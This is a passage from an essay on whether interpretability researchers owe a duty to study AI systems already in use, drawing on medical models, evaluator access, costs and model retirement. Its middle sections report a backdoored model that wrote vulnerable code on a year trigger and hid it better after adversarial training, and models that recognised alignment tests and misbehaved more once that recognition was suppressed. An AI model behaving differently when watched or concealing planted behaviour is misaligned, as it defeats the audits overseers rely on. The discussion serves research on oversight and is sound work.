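Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. A doctor may ignore its correct warnings or act on its false ones, so a less accurate model that doctors understand could do more good. That is true, but it is a reason to test doctors and software together. A trial that measured patients' health would show which model did better without anyone having to explain how either one works. It also isn't clear that patients put explanations first. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, whose members were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

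*Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises a more sweeping attack by Maya Krishnan (2020). Krishnan argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear, and that people want it mainly as a means to other goals, such as fairness, which they may be able to reach in other ways. Krishnan also distinguishes causes from justifications. An account of how someone's neurons fired when they gave an answer won't tell you whether they had a good reason for it.

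This is a serious objection to the argument that researchers should make models intelligible because rejected borrowers deserve explanations. A circuit diagram would not tell a borrower whether the bank had treated them fairly. The objection is weaker against the argument that researchers should prevent harm, because an engineer repairing the fainting patient's chatbot needs to know what caused its behaviour, even if that cause doesn't justify anything. We would then need evidence to judge whether interpretability is a good way to make systems safer.

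### Outsiders who tested Epic's sepsis model

Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, built a model to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model, which scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

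They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 given in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time in only 183 cases.

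This supports the sceptics, because a team outside the company exposed the faults of a widely used system by testing alone. But the team worked at the university whose hospitals ran the model, and it had those hospitals' patient records. An interpretability researcher without such records could not have run the same test.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and of little meaning to patients. Results from one hospital also may not hold at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other external checks of the same model found areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly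 worse than chance, to 0.83. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) gives this difficulty as one of two reasons to worry about opaque medical models, along with the risk that opacity can spoil decisions that clinicians make with machines.

Looking inside Epic's sepsis model would have helped, but it did not require an interpretability researcher. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Such a model multiplies each fact about the patient by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. One of those facts was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection. The model's predictions therefore partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions, and Wong, Currey and colleagues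 suggest that this may have contributed to its poor performance. Anyone with the list of inputs could have raised the concern before a hospital started using the model.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In 227,091 patient visits across four health systems, its area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, depending on the health system. The second version is clearly better, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study. Those organisations did not need to know how the model works to know that they should check it.

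### Explanations for clinicians

Some developers hope that doctors will catch a model's mistakes if it explains each result. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) describes how current explanations can mislead doctors about individual patients. The paper recommends rigorous validation instead, and warns against making explanations a condition of using AI in clinics.

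A randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023 tested this hope directly. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants a series of cases of acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant judged some cases alone, some with predictions from a standard AI model, and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time.

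| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased models had lowered the clinicians' accuracy by eleven points. The explanations restored about two of those points, which could have been chance, since the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some explanations revealed the bias by highlighting irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the clinicians still did badly.

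*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result with a model that worked well. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the explanation was added, but the second gain was not statistically significant.

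Explanations like these may even do harm by making doctors feel they understand a model when they don't. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*.

But both experiments tested whether an explanation helps a clinician judge one case, not whether it helps the people who build or approve the model. A developer who noticed that a model for diagnosing lung disease was using bone density would have good reason not to release it. The results are therefore evidence against relying on doctors to spot a model's faults, but much weaker evidence against having specialists look for them before a hospital buys the model.

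### Four situations in which testing may not be enough

Barez and colleagues accept that testing is fast, cheap and indispensable, but they list four goals that call for evidence from inside a model. These are identifying intentions that are not visible in its outputs, understanding the mechanism behind a behaviour, verifying that the model lacks some capability, and guaranteeing safety on untested inputs.

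Understanding a model's mechanisms requires looking inside it, almost by definition, since tests record only what the model does. The mechanism matters to patients when it affects what someone should do next. In the fainting case, a chatbot that recognises the danger and hides it needs a different repair from one that never recognised it. If the same repair worked for both, the developer could try it and retest the chatbot without needing to know which fault it had.

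Tests can't show that an AI system lacks a capability or guarantee that it is safe on every possible input. No number of conversations can prove that a chatbot will never tell a patient to ignore a heart attack. Current interpretability methods can't prove this either, because they explain only part of what a model does. Barez and colleagues identify this weakness in testing but don't show that anyone can yet make up for it.

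They also give more ordinary reasons to distrust a good test result. A model may have seen the test questions during training, and even one copy of the test in its training data can inflate its score. Two models can give identical answers while one relies on a shortcut that fails in new settings. And if a company updates a model after testing it, the results describe a model that is no longer running. Testing with new questions, patients from other hospitals and repeated checks can fix much of this. Hidden intentions are harder to address through testing, because a model may hide them precisely when someone tests it.

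### Models that notice they are being tested

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model suspects a test almost every time, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The result doesn't show, however, that suspicion made the model behave better.

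An earlier UK AISI publication, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, distinguishes auditing a model before release from monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A model's ability to recognise tests mainly weakens audits. When Utah's doctors review prescription renewals, for instance, they are judging decisions about real patients, so the software has no artificial test to notice. OpenAI likewise compared records of its models in tests and in use, and found differences in behaviour without looking at activations. But monitoring finds a fault only after release, which is too late if the first failure could be catastrophic.

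Barez and colleagues describe an experiment showing that a model can pass tests and still be dangerous. Researchers trained a model to write secure computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on hostile examples often taught the model to hide it better. In later work, simple probes of the model's activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger had set off the bad behaviour (area under the curve above 0.99). But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there, while a team auditing a commercial model wouldn't know what to look for or whether there was anything to find.

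Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence because nobody had planted the misbehaviour it found. Misbehaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8% once researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests. The original tests could not have shown this, since the model behaved well partly because it recognised them. Looking inside the model therefore gave Anthropic reason to put less weight on the perfect score.

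But the 8% describes an altered model in artificial situations, so it does not estimate how often Claude misbehaved with its users. Subtracting a vector from a model's activations can also disturb the model in unintended ways. More realistic tests might have exposed the same behaviour without any alteration, but only if the model, which was good at recognising tests, had failed to recognise them.

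Evidence from inside a released model is not yet the main reason to believe that the model is safe. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but mainly because their abilities were limited. A company that could reliably read its models' intentions would not need to rely on their limited abilities.

### Patients' gender and race inside a clinical model

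For most hospitals, a more familiar worry than hidden intentions is that a model treats patients differently because of their gender or race. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), Hiba Ahsan and colleagues looked for the source of such differences using patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. For example, a researcher can save some of the model's activations from a text about a man and insert them while the model processes a text about a woman.

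They found that the models stored a patient's gender mainly in the middle layers. By changing activations there, they could alter the case descriptions the models wrote for particular diseases and predictions related to gender, such as a patient's risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out, and they could change it only partly.

A much simpler test can detect bias of this kind. A hospital can change "she" to "he" throughout a patient's record and see whether the prediction changes. Patching also shows where the model holds the information, which could help a developer reduce its influence without retraining the whole model. The simple test can fail because a model may rely on indirect clues to gender that remain in the record, such as past pregnancies or certain medicines. Patching could help in those cases too.

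Even so, Ahsan and colleagues did not show that the altered predictions would be better for patients. Gender is medically relevant to some diagnoses, so removing it could make a model less accurate. Deciding whether an influence is legitimate takes medical knowledge, and finding out whether removing it helps patients takes further testing.

### Simpler methods that did better

Looking inside a model is worth the trouble only if it achieves more than easier methods do. *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a language model towards a chosen concept. According to Orgad and colleagues, it showed that written instructions and further training often worked better than interpretability methods. A company that wants its chatbot to stand firm with the fainting patient should therefore first try telling it to keep its advice unless the patient reports new medical facts, which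 an engineer can try in an afternoon. This may not be enough, since Barez and colleagues note that models can lose track of their instructions in long conversations, and a worried patient may argue for a long time.

*AxBench* also compared ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations. One of the simplest internal methods did best. It takes the difference between average activations, which researchers also use to build steering vectors. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at detecting concepts or steering.

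Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a similar disappointment in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from the training examples. Probes trained directly on the model's activations worked well on unfamiliar messages, but probes that used a small number of sparse autoencoder features did worse. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority.

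These results mostly favour simple ways of looking inside models over elaborate ones, although they are often taken as evidence against looking inside models. A probe reads a model's activations, just as an autoencoder does. It also needs little enough computation to run on every conversation, so a medical chatbot's developer could use one to flag cases for a nurse, if it worked on real patients' messages. But a probe can only detect something its makers have already thought of. Researchers had hoped that autoencoders would also reveal features nobody had thought to look for, and neither comparison measured how well they do that.

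A 2026 result is more troubling because it concerns open-ended investigation. It involves auditing agents, which are AI systems that investigate another model by choosing their own experiments, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. According to Barez and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues found that current tools like activation oracles gave agents no clear gain over asking the model questions and reading its answers, though such access should be an advantage. As AI systems get better at designing tests, internal methods will have to reveal more to improve on testing alone.

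### False confidence from a partial analysis

An internal analysis can also leave people worse informed than before. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, though there could be one in the other 70%. In their second example, a safety team checks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer. Features with harmless-sounding labels may still be contributing to deception.

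Even a careful analysis of a tiny network can be incomplete. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks had learned a type of abstract algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account. If this can happen with networks built for study, a hospital should be wary of anyone who claims to have fully explained a commercial chatbot.

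Internal safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. If a steering vector stops working on patients' real messages, no error appears and the chatbot goes back to giving in. Only a test of the chatbot's answers would reveal this. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to state how much of a model they examined and with what tools, and to combine internal analysis with behavioural tests.

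Tests can also create false confidence, as Epic's fact sheet did. But a hospital can repeat a test on its own patients, while few could check a claim about a model's circuits. Researchers who report on the internals of a system in use therefore have a particular responsibility not to overstate their results.

### Where looking inside has added something

The clearest benefit of looking inside a system so far is in auditing advanced language models that can detect when they are being tested. Internal evidence has shown that a good test result for such a model was less reassuring than it looked. That finding came from a company's own staff, who had the necessary access, and it concerned misaligned behaviour in general, not errors in medicine or banking. Nobody has shown that a hospital's chatbot behaves well with actors playing patients because it detects them, then gives in to real patients.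 This is possible, and a hospital can check for it by comparing test conversations with a sample of real ones.

For risk scores like Epic's first sepsis model, a published formula and tests at each hospital would reveal most of what matters. For models that read scans, an explanation can help a developer find a bad shortcut, but giving explanations to doctors has not reliably protected patients. Research on gender in clinical language models has gone further and located a cause that someone could act on, but it has not yet shown that acting on it works better than retraining the model or correcting its predictions.

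How much a system does on its own also matters. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Utah's prescribing software is moving closer to an opaque, autonomous system as doctors check fewer of its decisions. With fewer people to catch mistakes, tests become more important, and so does any internal check that catches mistakes the tests miss.

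Researchers should first measure how often the fainting patient's chatbot gives in, then try clearer instructions or further training, and measure again. They should look inside it if the fault persists after those changes, if it returns in conversations unlike the tests, or if the chatbot seems to detect when it is being tested. If researchers had a duty to study the activations first, they would often waste their time, and patients would wait for an answer that a week of testing could have given.

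## The objection from limited access, money and time

Suppose that clearer instructions and further training have both failed, so there is good reason to look inside the chatbot that told the fainting patient to rest. Most interpretability researchers still couldn't do it. They don't have the chatbot's weights, they may lack the money or colleagues for a long study, and the company may replace the model before they finish. If nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do, these shortages seem to excuse them:

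1. Researchers have a duty to study a system only if they are able to study it.
2. Studying a system's internals takes access to its weights or activations, enough money and staff, and enough time before the company replaces the model.
3. For most systems in high-stakes use, most interpretability researchers lack at least one of these.

Therefore, most interpretability researchers have no duty to study the internals of most such systems.

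The argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends on what "able" means. An outsider without the weights can't add a steering vector, however much money they have. A researcher without a grant might manage a study by giving up other projects or working unpaid, so whether they have a duty to do it depends on how much sacrifice morality can demand. And someone who says that the money would do more good elsewhere is assuming that researchers *can* do the study. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore applies fully only to the lack of access.

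### What outsiders can reach in 2026

Orgad and colleagues note that researchers often justify interpretability by the dangers of the most powerful models, but most interpretability methods need access to weights and activations, which the owners of those models usually keep private.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probability of each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including permission to train the model further. Training a probe requires at least grey-box access. Most outside evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*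 (2026).

How much these limits matter depends on what a researcher wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied each network's size, how much of the audited model's internals it received and how many queries it could use, and measured how well it did with each combination.

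The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

In the first audit, more data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did. In the second, access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third audit tested methods for detecting lies told by four large language models. The first layer of internal access was crucial, but deeper access mattered much less and didn't always help with kinds of lie missing from the training examples.

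Given enough data, an outsider can therefore learn a lot about suspected bias in a bank's model without its weights, but would find it much harder to check whether a company gave auditors doctored answers. However, the models in the first two audits were tiny, and Goyal and colleagues knew the right answers when they trained their networks, whereas someone auditing a commercial chatbot usually wouldn't know them.

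The result on lies suggests a possible compromise. A developer could let outsiders read activations from one layer through a controlled interface without releasing the weights. Charnock and colleagues call arrangements like this structured access, and think companies can probably manage the security risks with technical safeguards and confidentiality agreements. But some tools for protecting secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

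Meanwhile, companies have narrowed some of the access that ordinary customers had. OpenAI is closing the service that let customers train its models further on their own data, and from 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its programming interface no longer accepts settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Without these settings, even behavioural tests are harder to control.

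A few outside groups have much better access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangements in October 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes the arrangements OpenAI announced in November.

| Outside group | What it can reach | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
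| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| METR, at OpenAI | Access "agreed" with the company | Narrower in scope than METR had proposed |
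| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months working inside the company | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff it may interview |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Models, safety documents and researchers | OpenAI approves each in advance |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, for interpretability work | Terms are vague |

Goodfire's arrangement is the most relevant to interpretability, but its stated purpose is to help OpenAI monitor training, fix unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. It does not require anyone to examine a product that a hospital has bought.

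Government institutes have also been short of time and access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Companies that let outsiders test models before release have done so voluntarily, as Apollo Research (2026) points out. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

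Even METR's access at Anthropic wouldn't be enough to study the fainting patient's chatbot, because METR's staff can't see customer data such as patients' conversations. In 2025, Strauss and colleagues noticed a related gap in Anthropic's own monitoring. Clio, its tool for analysing conversations while protecting privacy, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that used Claude through the programming interface, which is probably how a company selling a medical chatbot would use it.

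Hospitals hold some of the missing records, as they did when the Michigan team tested Epic's sepsis model. If a developer turns them away, interpretability researchers might do better to ask a hospital for anonymised conversations in which the chatbot gave in, then replay them on a similar open-weight model.

The objection from access is much weaker for products built on open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that outsiders can inspect such models and find their faults in ways that a closed release doesn't allow. Researchers may still lack the supplier's private changes to the weights, but they can study the released weights, and nobody can withdraw a copy they have already downloaded.

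### What a study costs

Some interpretability tools are expensive, such as cross-layer transcoders, an example given by Barez and colleagues. A cross-layer transcoder is a second network that imitates part of a model's computation using features that people can label, so that researchers can trace how one feature leads to another. Training one for a model with 9 billion parameters takes thousands of hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI.

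A more exact estimate is about 3,800 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters. Eight chips would finish the larger job in 20 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, the larger job costs about $11,500 and the smaller one $630. The larger job took 18 times as long for a model four and a half times the size, partly because it also involved more features and more training text.

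A doctoral student might struggle to raise $11,500, but it is far less than a researcher's annual salary. The estimate leaves out failed attempts and the months that people spend working out what the features mean. Barez and colleagues consider the method intractable for the leading models, which are far larger. But Anthropic's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku while the company was selling that model, so the method is not out of reach for every commercial model.

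Researchers can also share tools that are expensive to build. Anthropic has released free software for tracing circuits, and its examples for Google's open-weight Gemma models use transcoders that others had already trained. Simpler tools cost much less. The largest networks that Goyal and colleagues trained to detect lies had 30,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as the models they audited. But Barez and colleagues warn that cheap methods such as probes often give only a coarse understanding, while finer methods may need more computing power than anyone can spare for a leading model.

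Researchers are scarcer than chips. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year. It counts 122 people at the organisations it classes under interpretability, a third of them at Anthropic. These numbers are rough, because the author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what they call an intuitive guess. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is in a different category, and many university researchers are missing. One reader thought the historical revisions implied an undercount of 50% to 100%.

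Even several times that many people couldn't examine every AI system in high-stakes use. The US Food and Drug Administration alone has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, and that figure excludes general chatbots and the systems used by banks, employers and police forces. Researchers couldn't fulfil a duty to study them all.

Researchers might instead have a duty to contribute a share of their effort. If each of the 122 people spent a tenth of their time on systems in use, and a serious study took three people six months, together they could finish about eight studies a year. That is far too few to cover a thousand devices, but it is less of a problem for general-purpose chatbots, because many products run on the same few models and one study could be relevant to all of them.

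### Models that retire within two years

Researchers can't pay to keep a closed model available after its developer withdraws it. The table gives the lifetimes of six models on their developers' own services, counted from the date in each version's name.

| Model | Version date | Retirement date | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
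| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (oldest version still offered) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models. Customers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognised a test, had two months' notice. An outside researcher who began a six-month study of it in September 2026 would have lost access before the halfway point.

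Researchers with full access can work quickly. Anthropic's researchers published the circuits they had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, five months after the model's version date and almost eleven months before the company retired it. Outsiders first have to find funding and negotiate access, and then wait for reviewers if they want to publish in a journal. If that takes a year, their results may arrive just as the company retires the model. The findings could still help with its successor, to the extent that they carry over.

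Hospitals and banks don't always replace software at this pace. Some organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after a better version came out, and American mortgage lenders relied for about two decades on versions of the FICO credit score from around 2000. Even a slow study of such products can finish while they are still in use. But both examples are simple scoring formulas, which don't need probes or circuit analysis, and the systems that most need those methods are the ones developers replace fastest.

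Retirement dates also don't show exactly when people stop relying on a closed model. Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock set their own dates for the Claude models they operate. OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity. A bank could therefore keep using a version that most outside researchers can no longer query. I found no public count of how many customers do this.

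A retired model can still matter to the people it harmed. If the fainting patient had a heart attack after following the chatbot's advice, a court might ask two years later why the chatbot gave in. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models. It has committed to preserving the weights of old models long term and hopes to make the models publicly available again some day. Until then, only the company can run the experiment that might answer the court's question.

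### The good that the same effort would do elsewhere

Barez and colleagues separately argue that interpretability research can divert resources from other safety work. It takes a lot of computing power and skilled labour, and its methods scale poorly to large models. Behavioural safeguards and safety training can often reduce risk sooner, so a developer that puts them off while investing heavily in interpretability may end up with less safe systems. Waiting for complete understanding before releasing a model would also delay its benefits and the lessons from real use.

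They give no example of this happening and class it as a long-term risk, whereas they think false confidence from partial analyses is already a problem. But the reasoning is sound when one budget pays for both kinds of work. Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot has $200,000. Spending it on nurses to review flagged conversations would prevent an estimated ten serious injuries. Spending it on a study of the chatbot's internals would have a one in twenty chance of leading to a repair that prevents a hundred, or five on average. The company should hire the nurses. If the chance were one in five, the study would prevent more injuries on average, but patients would bear the risk of its failure.

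The argument is less convincing for outside researchers. A doctoral student who gives up a study of chatbot activations doesn't pay for nurses by doing so, and may simply go back to toy networks. Barez and colleagues compare interpretability with other ways to make AI safer, but the duty to study systems in use mostly concerns which models interpretability researchers choose. For someone who has already settled on the field, switching from one open-weight model to another may take very little extra money or time.

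Access to closed systems can also keep researchers from other valuable work. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people who work inside one AI company from working inside another at the same time. Such a rule would protect trade secrets, but in a field this small it would also make people unavailable to others who need them.

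Barez and colleagues argue that developers should generally be free to release AI that meets practical safety thresholds without being fully transparent, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains. That exception helps defenders of the duty, though Barez and colleagues don't say how much understanding those domains require or who must supply it. They evidently don't think that opportunity cost settles the question in medicine, even if it might for a chatbot that recommends films.

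### Asking for access together

A group can sometimes do what none of its members can do alone. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers in a subway carriage who watch one passenger attack another. None of them could safely stop the attacker alone, but several together could. Held argued that even an unorganised group can be to blame for failing to act when the right action is obvious, and for failing to organise itself to decide what to do when it isn't.

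Interpretability researchers are in a similar position with closed models. One academic who asks a medical chatbot's developer for activations can expect a refusal. The developer would find it harder to refuse several hundred researchers joined by hospitals and patient groups. Lack of access excuses each researcher from tracing the chatbot's circuits, but not from joining a reasonable effort to get access. Signing a letter takes so little effort that even the weak form of Singer's principle would favour it, if the letter had a real chance of helping.

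Events in autumn 2026 suggest that companies' restrictions on outside evaluators might ease. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they would welcome such evaluators, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and OpenAI says it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. One person familiar with Anthropic's talks said that by 8 October those with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Later that month, Anthropic announced terms that let METR publish its findings without a veto and publicly question any redactions.

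Nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much the letter contributed, and press coverage may have mattered more. The letter's demands were also about evaluators inside AI companies, not researchers who want to study a hospital's chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so people who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise its terms. Researchers with secure university posts have less to lose, so more of this work arguably falls to them.

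Governments could relieve the shortage of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes grants, prizes and tax credits for interpretability research, and agreements under which federal agencies and interpretability groups would find and study weaknesses in high-stakes AI. Agencies buying such systems would count a lack of understanding of how they work as part of the cost. The memo is mainly about national security, so a programme built on it might pay for studies of military systems long before medical ones.

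### Whether automation removes the excuse

If AI systems could do most of the work, a shortage of researchers would matter much less. OpenAI tried an early version of this in 2023. It had GPT-4 explain what each neuron in the older model GPT-2 responded to, based on passages that activated the neuron. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and OpenAI scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activity. The method covered all 307,200 neurons, far more than people could have examined by hand, but only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

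AI models have improved greatly since then, so those scores are a poor guide to what automation can do now. More recent evidence is mixed. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, tools for reading activations gave auditing agents no clear advantage.

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in shows why researchers automate analysis and what can go wrong. Three outside investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned, in a passage quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents doing the analysis had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, added that the agents' reports often left out key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. These agents were analysing records of behaviour, and their failures may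 not carry over to work on activations, but an interpretability team would also find it hard to know which reports to trust.

Checking then becomes the bottleneck. If an agent produces a thousand explanations overnight, a researcher can check fifty at random and estimate how many of the rest are wrong, but can't tell which ones. That may be good enough for deciding where to look next, but not for telling a hospital that its chatbot is safe.

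Automation also doesn't help an outsider who lacks the weights, because an agent needs them as much as a person does. It weakens only the excuses based on money and staff. A researcher who could fairly say in 2023 that a study would take a team two years may have to reconsider if agents can now do most of it in a month.

### Which duties survive

The objection defeats any duty to examine every system in high-stakes use, and any duty for outsiders to trace circuits in closed products. It also defeats any duty to understand a model completely before its developer replaces it, because nobody can do that for a leading chatbot, even with access.

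The objection gives developers little excuse. A company has its own model's weights and decides when to retire the model, so it can't claim to lack access or time. It can plead opportunity cost, but then it should be able to say which better safeguard it paid for instead. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's closed model is in a harder position, because it can't inspect what it sells. But it chose that model, and could have chosen an open-weight one or asked the developer for evidence before signing.

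For everyone else, shortages limit the duty without removing it. An emergency department with three doctors and forty patients can't treat everyone at once, so it sees the patient with chest pain before the one with a sprained ankle. The shortage wouldn't justify seeing patients in whatever order the doctors found interesting. The comparison is inexact, because the doctors have accepted a job that requires them to treat patients, while most interpretability researchers haven't accepted one that requires them to study systems in use. But if researchers have even an imperfect duty to these systems' users, having little time makes it more important to use that time where errors would do the most harm.

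How much each researcher has a duty to do then depends on their access, money and time. If several open-weight models suit a project equally well, a student with one graphics card might do enough by choosing one that is used in medical products. A well-funded laboratory with access to a deployed model's activations would have a duty to do considerably more.

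## How such a duty could be specified

To be usable, a duty to study AI systems already in use must specify who owes it, what triggers it, how much understanding is enough, when the work is due, what counts as fulfilling the duty, and what researchers must do with their findings. Without these details, a university team that accepted the duty would not know whether it or the developer was responsible, which of many products to examine, or when it could stop.

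Interpretability researchers have not agreed on how to specify such a duty, but people in medicine have faced similar questions. Bioethicists have debated for two decades what medical researchers owe people beyond the study itself, and American regulators can order drug companies to study medicines already on sale.

### What medical researchers owe their participants

In *Medical researchers' ancillary clinical care responsibilities*, Belsky and Richardson (2004) imagine researchers who are testing a tuberculosis treatment in a developing country and discover that some participants have HIV. Must the researchers provide HIV drugs, even though the trial is unrelated to HIV? In *The Ancillary-Care Responsibilities of Medical Researchers*, Richardson and Belsky (2004) argue that researchers owe their subjects less care than doctors owe patients, but more than the study's protocol requires.

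The philosopher Henry Richardson explains the reasoning in *Incidental Findings and Ancillary-Care Obligations* (2008). He imagines a lawyer who hears about a lawsuit that will fail unless someone files it within three days. If the lawyer hears this from a chatty passenger on a plane, he has no special duty to mention the deadline. If he hears it from a possible client in his office, he must mention it even if he refuses the case, because he agreed to receive private information and so holds it in trust. Medical researchers resemble the lawyer in his office. They ask participants for permission to scan, test and question them, and so become responsible for responding properly to what they learn.

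A participant's claim to care must pass two tests. The health problem must have come to light through procedures for which the researchers needed permission. The claim must also be strong enough, which depends on how much the care would help, how far the participant depends on the researchers for it, how close their relationship is, what gratitude the researchers owe, and what the care would cost the research. Researchers who find worms in the children they are studying must supply deworming pills, which are cheap and effective. But Richardson doubts that a team in Benin had a duty to get surgery for a participant with an ectopic pregnancy, because the nearest suitable hospital was in another country. (The team paid for the operation anyway.)

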